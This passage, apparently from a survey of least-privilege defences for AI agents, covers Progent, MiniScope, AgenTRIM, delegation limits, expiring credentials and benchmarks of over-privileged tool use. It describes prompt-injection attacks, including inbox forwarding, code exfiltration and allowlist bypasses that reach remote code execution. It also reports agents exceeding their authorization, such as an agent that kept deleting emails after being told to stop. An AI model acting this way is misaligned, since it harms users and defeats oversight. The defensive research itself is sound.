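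Hand-written rules can be very effective on a known set of tasks. Shi and colleagues wrote rules that stopped every attack in ASB, a benchmark that tests ten kinds of agent against prompt injection. The researchers presumably knew which of the benchmark's tools to trust, but a developer facing new attacks would not. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people easily make mistakes in such rules, and that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete.

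People can write in advance the few rules that should hold for all tasks, such as a company's ban on sending customer records outside the company, even though they can't write rules for every request a user might make. Progent checks these general rules first, and the rules for a particular task cannot override them.

### Rules inferred from the request

For individual tasks, Progent has a language model write the rules from the user's request and the list of tools. The model does this before the agent has read anything else, so an outsider has had no chance to influence it. Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and 629 versions of them that contain injected instructions. The initial rules alone cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%.

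Some requests don't contain enough information for a full set of rules. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of the user's recent emails to Slack, so the agent needs access to more emails and to Slack. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The legitimate and malicious requests both arrive by email, and both require more access.

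Progent handles this in stages. After a tool call, the rule-writing model decides whether the rules might need to change, without reading the tool's result. Only if it decides they might does it read the result and propose new rules. A solver, a program that can settle certain logical questions exactly, then compares the two versions. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that rules *P* allow. Progent applies the new rules *P*′ automatically if

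*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

because they then allow nothing that the old ones did not. Otherwise they expand the agent's access, and Progent asks for approval. In the example, the solver would flag both the use of Slack and the forwarding of the inbox. It cannot tell which is legitimate, but an attacker who misleads the rule-writing model can no longer expand the agent's access unnoticed.

With these updates, attack success fell to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. But Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The figures therefore measure how well a language model writes rules, and little of the protection that the solver adds. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions,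 so the reviewer had little to review. *Extending the Formalism* warns that a poisoned tool result may lead the updates to loosen the rules, and a reviewer who approves everything would not prevent that.

In MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues avoid relying on a language model to decide how much access is enough. The agent submits its plan as a list of calls, and MiniScope calculates the narrowest set of OAuth scopes that covers them. It first works out from each service's documentation which operations each scope permits. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a poor total, because several scopes may permit the same operation. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope instead solves an optimization problem over all the calls together. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if it requests scope *v* and 0 if it does not, and let cost(*v*) be the number of operations that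 *v* permits. MiniScope minimizes

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

on the condition that at least one requested scope permits each call in the plan. If the agent lacks any of these scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can grant them once, for the session or permanently.

A task may have more than one minimal scope, a possibility that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes this omission. Suppose a task needs only operation A, but the available scopes permit either A and B or A and C. Neither scope contains the other and both permit two operations, so someone has to decide whether B or C is the safer extra permission.

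Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with language models that chose the scopes themselves. Leading models of late 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found a minimal set in 70–83% of cases. When they erred, they usually requested too much. Newer models may do better, but MiniScope's method also takes much less computation than asking a model, and it added only 1–6% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked the user to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. The study did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops.

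MiniScope finds the least access that the agent's *plan* needs, which may not be what the user's task needs. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, an email instructs the agent to delete the email after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly calculates that the plan requires full access to Gmail. The attack fails only if the user finds this suspicious and refuses. If the user has already chosen "always allow" for full access, MiniScope will not ask.

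### Narrowing at every step

A single policy for a whole task leaves a dangerous tool available throughout, even if the agent needs it only once. AgenTRIM (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) changes the available tools as the task proceeds. Before anyone uses the agent, AgenTRIM searches the agent's code for tools and runs test prompts to confirm that each tool exists and check what it does. It then labels each tool, by default as low-risk if it only reads and high-risk if it makes lasting changes.

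At each step of a task, the agent proposes one or more tool calls. If they are all low-risk, the agent keeps access to every low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, it gets only the tools it proposed. If they are a mixture, AgenTRIM postpones the high-risk calls. A second language model then judges each high-risk call against a short summary of the task and its progress, without access to the agent's reasoning.

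This judge is essential because the filter lets an injected call through if the agent proposes no low-risk calls alongside it. The summary is partly based on tool outputs, so an attacker might be able to influence the judge too.

On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM reduced the attack success rate from 24.3% to 2.3%. Agents also completed 77.1% of ordinary tasks, up from 71.1%, probably because the progress summaries kept them from calling the same tool repeatedly. But tasks took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used a single injection, which asked the agent to visit a web page. AgenTRIM classifies that action as low-risk, and the injection worked about half the time.

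These results are hard to compare with Progent's. Both teams ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model, but 39.9% of attacks on the undefended agent succeeded in one study and 24.3% in the other. Betser and colleagues report that Progent noticeably reduces useful work, whereas Shi and colleagues found little change. Betser and colleagues took their figures for Progent from another paper because they could not reproduce the system from its documentation.

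Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, withhold a dangerous tool until the agent has both a reason and an authorization to use it. In their method, risk-aware causal gating, every tool has a contract that lists what must be true before it can run, what becomes true afterwards, how risky it is, and which authorizations it requires. Sending an email, for example, requires a confirmed recipient. At each step, the method does the following:

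1. It searches for the cheapest sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal.
2. It takes the tools in that sequence that could run next.
3. It removes any risky tool that lacks an authorization.
4. If nothing is left, it offers the least risky trusted tool that can obtain the authorization. If there is no such tool, it stops and asks for help.

The method scores each sequence by adding the number of tools in it to λ times their total risk, and it prefers lower scores. A low-risk tool has a risk of 0, a medium-risk one 1 and a high-risk one 4. The designer chooses λ, which is 2 by default. At that value, the risk of one high-risk tool adds as much to the score as eight extra low-risk steps, so the method will choose a considerably longer sequence to avoid a high-risk tool.

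Iyer and Babu tested seven models on 80 tasks, with three wordings of an injected instruction per task. They compared their method, risk-aware gating, with an earlier one that also offers only the tools needed next but ignores risk. Every model made the injected high-risk call in 25% of trials under the earlier method, and none did under risk-aware gating. With risk-aware gating, all seven models still completed every task that legitimately required a high-risk tool, but they used about 17% more tokens.

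The uniform result follows from the design of the test. A model can't call a tool that the harness has removed, and the 25% corresponds to the 20 tasks, all written by Iyer and Babu, in which the earlier method offered a dangerous tool too soon. In a more informative test, injected text could forge an authorization, and the rate of injected calls went back up to 25%. The method is therefore only as good as its rules about what counts as authorization. In the benchmark, reading a file is enough to approve its deletion, which a cautious designer would not accept. Someone also has to express the goal and the contracts formally, which is feasible for sending an email but much harder for finding out why a program crashes.

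### Delegation that can only shrink

A narrow grant is of little use if it widens when one agent hands work to another. Surapani and colleagues call this widening "authority drift". An orchestrating agent might give a sub-agent only a rough description of its job, along with a credential that identifies the software but not the user or the purpose. The service at the end of the chain then receives a valid credential but cannot check whether the user authorized the action.

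The standard remedy is a rule that access may only shrink as agents pass it on:

*G*(child) ⊆ *G*(parent)

A harness can enforce this by giving the child only the permissions that it requests and its parent has. For example, if the parent can read repositories A and B and write to A, a child that requests permission to read A and write to B can only read A. The same rule applies to the child's own sub-agents, so no agent down the chain can have more access than the first.

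The rule sets only an upper limit, so a sub-agent that inherits all of its parent's access still satisfies it. Someone still has to decide how much access each sub-agent should request. In CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the agent that delegates a subtask also proposes how much access to give. CapScope sets a ceiling for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available, and sub-agents derive their access from that ceiling. A malicious file might therefore influence what an agent requests, but it can't influence the ceiling.

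Delegation across several companies' systems needs credentials that carry their own limits. Surapani and colleagues describe macaroons, a type of access token to which the holder can add conditions before passing it on. An agent could limit the token to a single recipient, a set period or a maximum number of uses. Any condition, such as "only for this week's report", achieves nothing unless the service that receives the token can interpret it.

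Reducing access also does not stop two sub-agents from combining their access, as when one copies a secret to a shared folder and another sends it out. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat an agent and its sub-agents as one when applying rules against forbidden combinations. If one has read private data, the resulting restrictions apply to all of them.

### Credentials that expire with the task

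Access can be too long-lasting as well as too broad. If an agent needs two minutes to post a comment but its token lasts an hour, the agent has access it doesn't need for the other 58 minutes. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes between authorizing each call correctly and maintaining least privilege over the lifetime of a grant. A system could authorize every call correctly and still leave the agent with access it will never need again.

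The worst kind of credential is a permanent key that works for anyone who has it until someone revokes it. Surapani and colleagues recommend issuing credentials only when an action requires them. Because an agent needs some credential to request another, they use two. The first proves only which program is running. The second permits the action, and the system issues it after checking the user, the policy and the proposed call.

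Parkinson and colleagues note that an app on GitHub can already obtain a token that covers only named repositories and permissions and expires after an hour. MiniScope goes further by keeping the user's real credentials away from the agent. The agent attaches a session token to each call. MiniScope checks the call, replaces the token with the real credential and forwards the call to the service. When the session ends, MiniScope discards any permissions that the user did not make permanent.

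Credentials that expire give an attacker less time to use them, but a leak can take seconds, as Parkinson and colleagues point out. They recommend banning irreversible actions outright or requiring separate approval for each one.

### When nobody knows the task's needs in advance

All these measures assume that someone can work out *N*, but even the user's request may not settle what the task needs. An agent that has to fix a failing build might need one source file, a configuration file in another repository, or a new version of a package, and it can find out which only by looking. A policy set before then may block something the agent needs or allow more than the task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues see a conflict between limiting an agent's access and letting it do its job, because more access generally helps an agent complete its task.

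One approach is to start an agent with little access and add more when it needs it. According to *Incomparable Minima*, the MCP standard recommends this. The weakness is that users may approve the additions too readily. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor of coding agents whose users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been legitimate, but someone who approves nearly everything is likely to approve the occasional malicious request too.

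An inferred policy can be useful without being exactly right. If the commenting agent gets five tools in one repository but needs only two, it has three unneeded tool-repository pairs, compared with over a thousand under the original token. Progent's initial rules were sometimes wrong but still stopped most of the attacks that had worked before.

A designer can also limit how much access a wrong inference can grant. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a classifier that estimates what a task needs with a ceiling for each job role and a list of forbidden combinations. If the classifier overestimates, the ceiling and the list still apply. Christodorescu and colleagues want policy languages precise enough to calculate how a new rule changes an agent's total access. Progent's solver already makes one such calculation when it checks whether new rules expand access.

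### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues accept that nobody will predict *N* reliably, and propose that access should expand when necessary and then shrink back. Under "elastic least privilege", an agent has a small baseline of permanent access. It can request more within limits its owner sets, and a ceiling rules out certain permissions and combinations of permissions altogether. Extra access is temporary, and each minute of it uses up part of a budget that slowly refills. When the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline.

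The price per minute is

*s* × Σ *h* · *w*

where the sum runs over all the extra permissions the agent has at that moment. The power *w* of a permission is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, chiefly that of untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to affect the outside world. It is 1.5 with one of these three and 3 with two. The system refuses the third at any price.

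Expired access still counts towards the forbidden combination. An agent that has read private code still has that code in its context after the lease ends, so it is still not allowed to publish until the system discards that context.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a short simulation, using parameters they chose for it. An agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Read access costs 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together cost 12. The agent starts with read access, requests write access only when it is ready to make the change, and gives up both as soon as it finishes. It has write access for six minutes, and the total cost is 93 units. Requesting both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would have cost 240 units.

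In another task, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository a minute. The rate charged against its budget climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the remaining budget cannot cover the ninth repository. The agent's owner gets a single request for access to 22 private repositories, during a task meant to summarize some issues. The budget runs out about 18 minutes after the first request. By then the agent has been able to read eight private repositories, so the budget only limits the damage. The ceiling prevents the leak by blocking both attempts to publish.

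Nobody has yet built and tested such a system. The agent would see the prices, but we don't know whether this would lead models to choose lower-priced plans. The ceiling, the leases and the budget would work even if the model ignored the prices, as long as every credential the agent can use goes through the system and someone has labelled the tools correctly. If a tool can send data out but its label omits this, the system could fail to stop the agent from completing the forbidden combination.

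An attacker could also use up the budget to stop the agent from working. Some legitimate tasks break the rules, such as moving private code into a public repository after reading comments from strangers. The owner would have to approve an exception for these tasks and recognize when the same request came from an attacker.

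## Whether models choose the less powerful tool on their own

If an agent reliably chose the weakest tool that would do a job, giving it a broad set of commands would be less dangerous, and nobody would have to work out in advance what each task needs. Several studies in 2026 tested how close models come to this. Some measured what models choose when nobody is trying to mislead them, and others measured what someone can get them to do. These results should be considered separately because a model that is careful by default may still be easy to persuade.

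### Choosing among tools that all work

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studies "over-privileged tool selection", in which an agent uses a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would suffice. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios with no attacker. Each gives the agent a request and six simulated tools, of which three are standard and three are stronger, for example because they use administrator rights or skip the usual checks. Any of the six can complete the task alone.

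In one scenario, a user asks an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, first called an ordinary enrolment tool, which returned an error message with a request to retry because the service was briefly unreachable. The model then called an administrative tool that forced the enrolment through, without retrying the first tool or trying the other two ordinary ones.

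In every scenario, the first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error and the second succeeds, while the stronger tools always work. Yang and colleagues recorded how often an agent used a stronger tool within five turns, before it had tried all three standard ones. Among eleven models, the rate ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, and six models exceeded 30%. GPT-5.2 did this in 53 scenarios (9.7%). In only 5 of them it chose a stronger tool immediately, in 13 after one standard tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

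In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect of failures by running the same scenarios without them. Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios without failures, but used one too early in 56.6% of scenarios with them. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. They did not run this comparison on the leading models.

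Timeouts and maintenance are routine in real systems, so a model that looks restrained in a demonstration where every tool works may behave differently in use. An outsider who could make an ordinary tool fail might push an agent towards a stronger one without giving it any instructions, though neither study tested this.

How often a model overreaches also depends on the kind of extra power the stronger tools offer. Qwen3.5-397B overreached in 42% of the scenarios where these tools offered higher authority and 46% where they bypassed safeguards, but only 13% where they affected more users or systems than necessary. Yang and colleagues suggest that models prefer tools that remove an obstacle to the task.

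### Telling the model to prefer less access

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model. Yang and colleagues told three small Qwen models to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same privilege level before using a more powerful tool. This made them choose over-privileged tools less often, but the effect was smaller after standard tools had failed.

An instruction to prefer the weaker tool may not help if the model can't tell which tool is weaker. Parkinson and colleagues therefore added a label to each tool's description, giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The label might be "write, cost 3/10" for a tool that changes an employee's manager through the normal personnel system, and "administer, cost 8/10" for one that overwrites the database directly. Elastic least privilege, which three of the same researchers proposed, would also show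 agents the cost of their access. In Parkinson and colleagues' experiment, the labels were only information, and the agent could ignore them.

Eight models were tested on all 544 scenarios. In the table, "early" is the percentage of scenarios in which a model used a stronger tool before trying every standard one. "Ever" is the percentage in which it used a stronger tool at any point.

| Model | Early: no help | Early: labels | Early: instruction | Early: both | Ever: no help | Ever: both |
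|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 70.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 87.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 62.9 | 51.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 87.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 77.2 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 2.4 |
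| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 3.3 |

The labels reduced early use on every model except Claude, which already had almost no early use. For DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT-5.2, they worked about as well as the instruction. The extra text alone did not cause the reductions. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced the labels with typical response times in the same format, early use did not fall significantly on any model and rose on two.

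The "ever" columns are less encouraging. Even with both labels and the instruction, five of the eight models used a stronger tool in at least 39% of scenarios. ToolPrivBench does not penalize an agent that uses a stronger tool after trying all three standard ones, even though each of those would have worked on a second call. Labels alone often only delayed the use of a stronger tool. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without help tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a stronger one. With labels, it got errors from all three standard tools before using the same stronger tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked.

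A low rate doesn't always mean the model found a safer way to do the job. Claude usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Without help, it completed only a fifth of the tasks. Stopping after three failures is reasonable and safer than forcing a change through, but the user still has to finish the job. Llama's low rate is less reassuring, because Llama often called a tool that did not exist after an error. Its rate was 55.9% in the June study and 12.9% here, so the rates can depend heavily on how researchers run a model.

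The labels don't have to be perfect. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, two small models kept most of the benefit, although this test used only 100 scenarios. But a model may also follow a false label. A tool's supplier could assign a dangerous tool a low cost, so the labels have to come from someone the developer trusts.

Written limits can fail even when they are specific. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the full text of a skill that stated what it permitted, then had them choose tools for a request. The models failed in 45–67% of cases, mostly by choosing tools outside the smallest sufficient set. This measure is strict because it counts an unnecessary tool as over-privileged even if the tool is no more powerful than the others. The failure rate rose to 71–96% when the request was close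 to the skill's stated limit, which is where a written limit is most needed.

### Training the preference into the model

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training may not make them more careful with powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested one such training method, AgentAlign, on two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on a separate test of harmful requests fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Enrolling a student is a harmless request, so training a model to recognize harmful requests does not teach it to use a less powerful tool for that task.

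Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better. Yang and colleagues first trained models on worked examples that compared the tools' permissions. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded models most for finishing with standard tools and penalized them for using a stronger one too soon. This reduced the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

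The training scenarios were new, but they followed the benchmark's pattern, in which a standard tool fails once and then works. A model could have learned that a second try always succeeds, which is not true of real services.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) provides a better test of whether such training carries over. Tu and Tu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks of their own, using a reward that penalized access beyond what each task required. On 500 of their own held-out tasks, the share of runs the model completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. On ToolPrivBench, however, the trained model made over-privileged choices in 45.0% of scenarios, compared with 45.2% for the untrained model.

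The training did make the model more responsive to an instruction to prefer less access, which lowered the rate to 41.2% for the untrained model and 37.9% for the trained one. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench's scenarios, and the rate fell to 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it. The model learned restraint mainly in situations like those it had practised, though a much larger one might generalize better. Tu and Tu recommend using such training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

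### When someone pushes for the forbidden tool

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared restricting an agent by instruction with enforcing the restriction outside the model, while a user pressed for something the agent was not allowed to do. In one of the 200 tasks, someone claims to be the chief financial officer and tells an analytics agent to override its access controls and issue a $5,000 refund. Other tasks imply the forbidden action without naming it, or attach it to a legitimate request. Each agent saw 71 to 182 tools, only some of them inside its authorized area.

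Uppala tested three fairly small models under three conditions. In the first, the models had all the tools and no guidance. In the second, the prompt included an allowlist and told them to call nothing else. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and its tools) removed unauthorized tools from the list before the model saw it and refused any unauthorized call.

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
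|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The figures are the share of tasks in which the model chose an unauthorized tool. Uppala's abstract presents the 48–68% range as what happens despite explicit instructions, but the results give it for models that weren't told which tools were off limits, so it doesn't show disobedience. The middle column is the fair test of whether models follow an instruction. Haiku was most susceptible to claims of special authority, choosing an unauthorized tool in 22% of those tasks even with the allowlist.

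Uppala also required the models to call a tool every time, so they could not refuse. In a separate test, Uppala let them refuse and gave them 100 requests that their authorized tools could not satisfy. With the allowlist in the prompt, Haiku made no call in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. The requirement to call a tool may therefore explain many of Haiku's violations in the main test. But Haiku also succeeded at fewer than a fifth of the legitimate requests, so its result may partly reflect a general tendency not to use tools.

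The zeros in the last column follow from the proxy's design. They would hold for any model, as long as the tools have correct labels and attackers can't forge the agent's identity or tamper with the tool list. The proxy added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request for the tool list. However, the proxy can't make the model choose sensibly among the remaining tools. With the proxy on, Llama still called a tool in 71% of the cases where no permitted tool could do what the user asked.

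In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without an attacker. They used 286 tasks based on real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's instructions. In one, the user lets an agent consult a developer forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there under the user's name. Agents did something outside their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, because the tasks recreate situations in which agents had already overstepped.

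In matched tasks, the agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as vague instructions, and in 17.6% when the task contained a malicious injection. Developers may have trained these models more against injections than against excessive helpfulness. Attackers could still be the bigger problem despite the lower rate, because they choose the action, while an accidental overstep may be trivial.

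Resistance to attackers is improving. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports that attackers in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. None of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded. But even a small chance of success adds up over many attempts.

### What restraint can add to enforcement

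Enforcement determines which tools an agent can use, but the agent still chooses among them. A payments agent behind Uppala's proxy can call every payments tool, including ones more powerful than its current job requires. No practical policy will block every unneeded tool, because a task's needs are hard to predict. Labels, instructions and training can make the agent less likely to use the unneeded tools that remain available. They may also reduce unnecessary permission requests, leaving users with fewer prompts to approve without thinking.

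A model's restraint can't replace enforcement because it varies with things the developer doesn't control. A model may be careful until a server times out, or follow a limit until a request comes close to it. An instruction can also disappear from the model's working memory. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but to wait for her approval before acting. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the instruction appears to have been lost when the agent condensed her large inbox to fit that memory. The agent began deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop. A rule in the harness that blocked deletion would still have applied after the instruction was lost.

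In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents sharing a computer system never took an action outside their assignment unless it appeared in their list of options. Some newer models declined such actions when listed, but not reliably, and for reasons unrelated to the limits of their assignment. These results support removing a tool from the list rather than telling the model not to use it. Enforcement outside the model prevented the harm from these actions, but an agent could still cause harm by misreporting its own state, which its assignment allowed it to report.

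A developer can therefore use both, enforcing limits on any call that could do serious harm. Where the remaining tools differ only modestly in power, a clear instruction and trustworthy labels take little effort to add and will often lead the agent to choose the weaker one.

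## Read-only access by default, and how write access is granted

Without knowing much about a task, a developer can let an agent read but require it to get permission before changing anything. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access by default, but only to writing. Most tasks begin with reading, so the agent can start immediately, and by the time it requests write access, it can specify the change.

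### What read-only access prevents

An agent that can only read cannot delete a database, alter a customer's record or publish faulty code. It also cannot make changes that affect later sessions, like those made in the attacks on Amp's settings and ChatGPT's memory.

Read-only access does much less to protect secrets. An agent can read any password file its account can open, and it can send the contents out through several operations that count as reading. Fetching a web page sends the page's address to a server, and the address can contain stolen data. The name lookups that leaked access keys from Claude Code worked in a similar way. On Windows, opening a file whose path names another machine may send that machine the user's login credentials, so Claude Code prompts the user before running an otherwise read-only command that contains such a path.

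Web requests are harder to classify. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier allows read-only web requests by default and blocks sending sensitive data to outside addresses. A request for a page whose address contains a password fits both descriptions, so the outcome depends on whether the classifier detects the password. Codex avoids part of this problem by answering web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains, so a search sends nothing to the page's owner. OpenAI presents the index as protection against a different risk, injected text on live pages.

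It is more dependable to keep secrets where the agent can't read them and to limit outgoing network traffic.

### Why the resource has to enforce the limit

Suppose an analytics agent has a tool that sends queries to a database, and the harness permits any query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading. In some databases, that would let through a SELECT query that calls a stored function to change data. If the tool logs in with a database role that has no write permission, the database refuses the change, however the query is worded. The administrator must also block that role from calling any function that runs with its owner's rights, since the agent could use the function as a confused deputy to make changes its own role doesn't allow.

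The same reasoning applies to files and online services. If an administrator mounts a folder as read-only, the operating system refuses every write to it, whether the attempt comes from an editing tool, a shell command or a script. If an agent's GitHub token permits only reading, GitHub refuses any change the agent tries to make with it. These checks take place where the data is, so nobody has to predict what a command will do.

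Claude Code's built-in list of read-only shell commands shows how difficult it is to predict what a command will do. Common programs for listing, printing and searching files are on the list and run without a prompt, but Anthropic has had to add many exceptions. Claude Code may prompt the user if a command contains a wildcard, because the shell could expand the wildcard into an option that deletes files. It also prompts if a command that lists running processes might print their environment variables. It prompts for any command longer than 10,000 characters because it can't analyse one that long. Users who write their own rules face the same difficulty, and Anthropic calls rules that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile".

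### Permitted programs that can do more

In October 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits published *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, which describes attacks on three popular, unnamed agents. The attacks achieved remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine. All three agents required human approval for dangerous commands but let supposedly safe ones run without it. Each attack used a single prompt to get past the approval step through little-known options of those supposedly safe commands.

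The first agent's allowlist included a program that runs unit tests, with any options. One option runs the tests through another program, so a request to run the tests could start programs that were not on the allowlist.

The second agent was stricter. It blocked the options best known for starting other programs and required approval to create a file. But the testers found a version-control command that could save its output to a file, and a search program that could pass files to another program. They used the first to create a script and the second to run it.

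The third agent used a separate tool for each job instead of an allowlist of shell commands. Its file-search tool inserted the model's search term directly into a command. When the search term looked like a command-line option, the search program treated it as one and ran a file that the agent had just created.

The third flaw is easy to fix because many programs accept a marker that means "no more options after this point". The others are harder to fix because blocking every option would make the programs nearly useless, and blocking only the dangerous ones requires knowing hundreds of options across many programs. IBM's testers defeated the GitHub assistant's allowlist in much the same way. Trail of Bits considers allowlists "fundamentally flawed" without a sandbox. It ranks a sandbox as the best defence, followed by dedicated tools that validate their input, with a bare list of commands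 last.

Trail of Bits gives no success rates, and the three vendors may have fixed these flaws. Some products have become stricter. For example, in Claude Code's Manual mode, a general rule allowing the file-search program no longer covers searches that also delete files or run commands. This kind of fix covers only the options that someone has already thought of.

### When a tool describes itself as read-only

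Agents also use tools from outside suppliers, and the harness may have little information about what those tools do. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a supplier can attach hints that indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive and whether it reaches outside systems. The harness should treat a tool without hints as one that writes, may destroy data and reaches outside systems.

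These hints are unverified claims. The July 2026 version of the standard (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026) requires a harness to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The standard's maintainers explain in a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that a server can claim to be read-only and "delete your files anyway". They advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox.

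In practice, the rule depends on how a harness decides which servers to trust. Model Context Protocol reports that most harnesses trust a server once the user has installed it, and that harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. A user may therefore believe that the harness has checked a tool when it has only repeated the supplier's description.

OpenAI's Codex always requires approval for a tool whose own hints mark it as destructive, even if they also mark it as read-only. This is a sensible way to handle conflicting hints, because an unnecessary approval prompt does less harm than the loss of files that could result from trusting a false read-only hint.

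The standard also lets a server enforce the limit itself by listing only the tools that the caller's credentials permit, so an agent with a read-only token would not see the tools that write data. GitHub offers a read-only mode, but only about 17% of users turn it on.

### Ways to grant write access

The narrowest grant of write access covers one action. The agent asks to run a particular command, the user agrees, and the next command needs a new decision. This suits a task with one or two important changes, such as sending an email, but it becomes tedious when an agent has to edit thirty files and run the tests after each edit.

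A grant can instead be temporary. If a Claude Code user approves file edits in general, the approval ends with the session. But according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command creates a permanent rule for that project. Shell commands therefore get the longer grant, even though they can usually do more damage than edits to project files.

The third approach is to let the agent prepare a change that takes effect only after review. An email agent can save a draft, a coding agent can work on a separate branch, and a server management tool can do a dry run, which lists the changes it would make without making them. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a plan, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan.

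People seem to review plans more critically than individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Some of this difference probably has nothing to do with safety, because a user may reject a harmless plan to get a different design. But a plan also shows the user what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often does not.

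Review gives little protection if the agent can approve its own work. Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from approving its own pull request, merging one that no human has approved, or disabling the project's automatic checks. Many projects also run code from a new branch automatically before anyone reviews it, sometimes with access to passwords, so Anthropic has the classifier look for changes on any branch that would leak secrets.

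The change that takes effect should also be the one the reviewer saw. A dry run can be out of date by the time someone approves it, because the data may have changed. Approving a plan in Claude Code switches the session to a mode in which the agent can edit, so later edits may differ from the ones in the plan.

### Mailspring: agents that change an email program

In *User-Guided Evolution*, Dong, Tinnes and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system with much tighter write access. Users of Mailspring, an open-source email program, described a new feature in ordinary language, and agents then changed the program's code. Users never saw the code, so they could not catch a bad edit by reading it.

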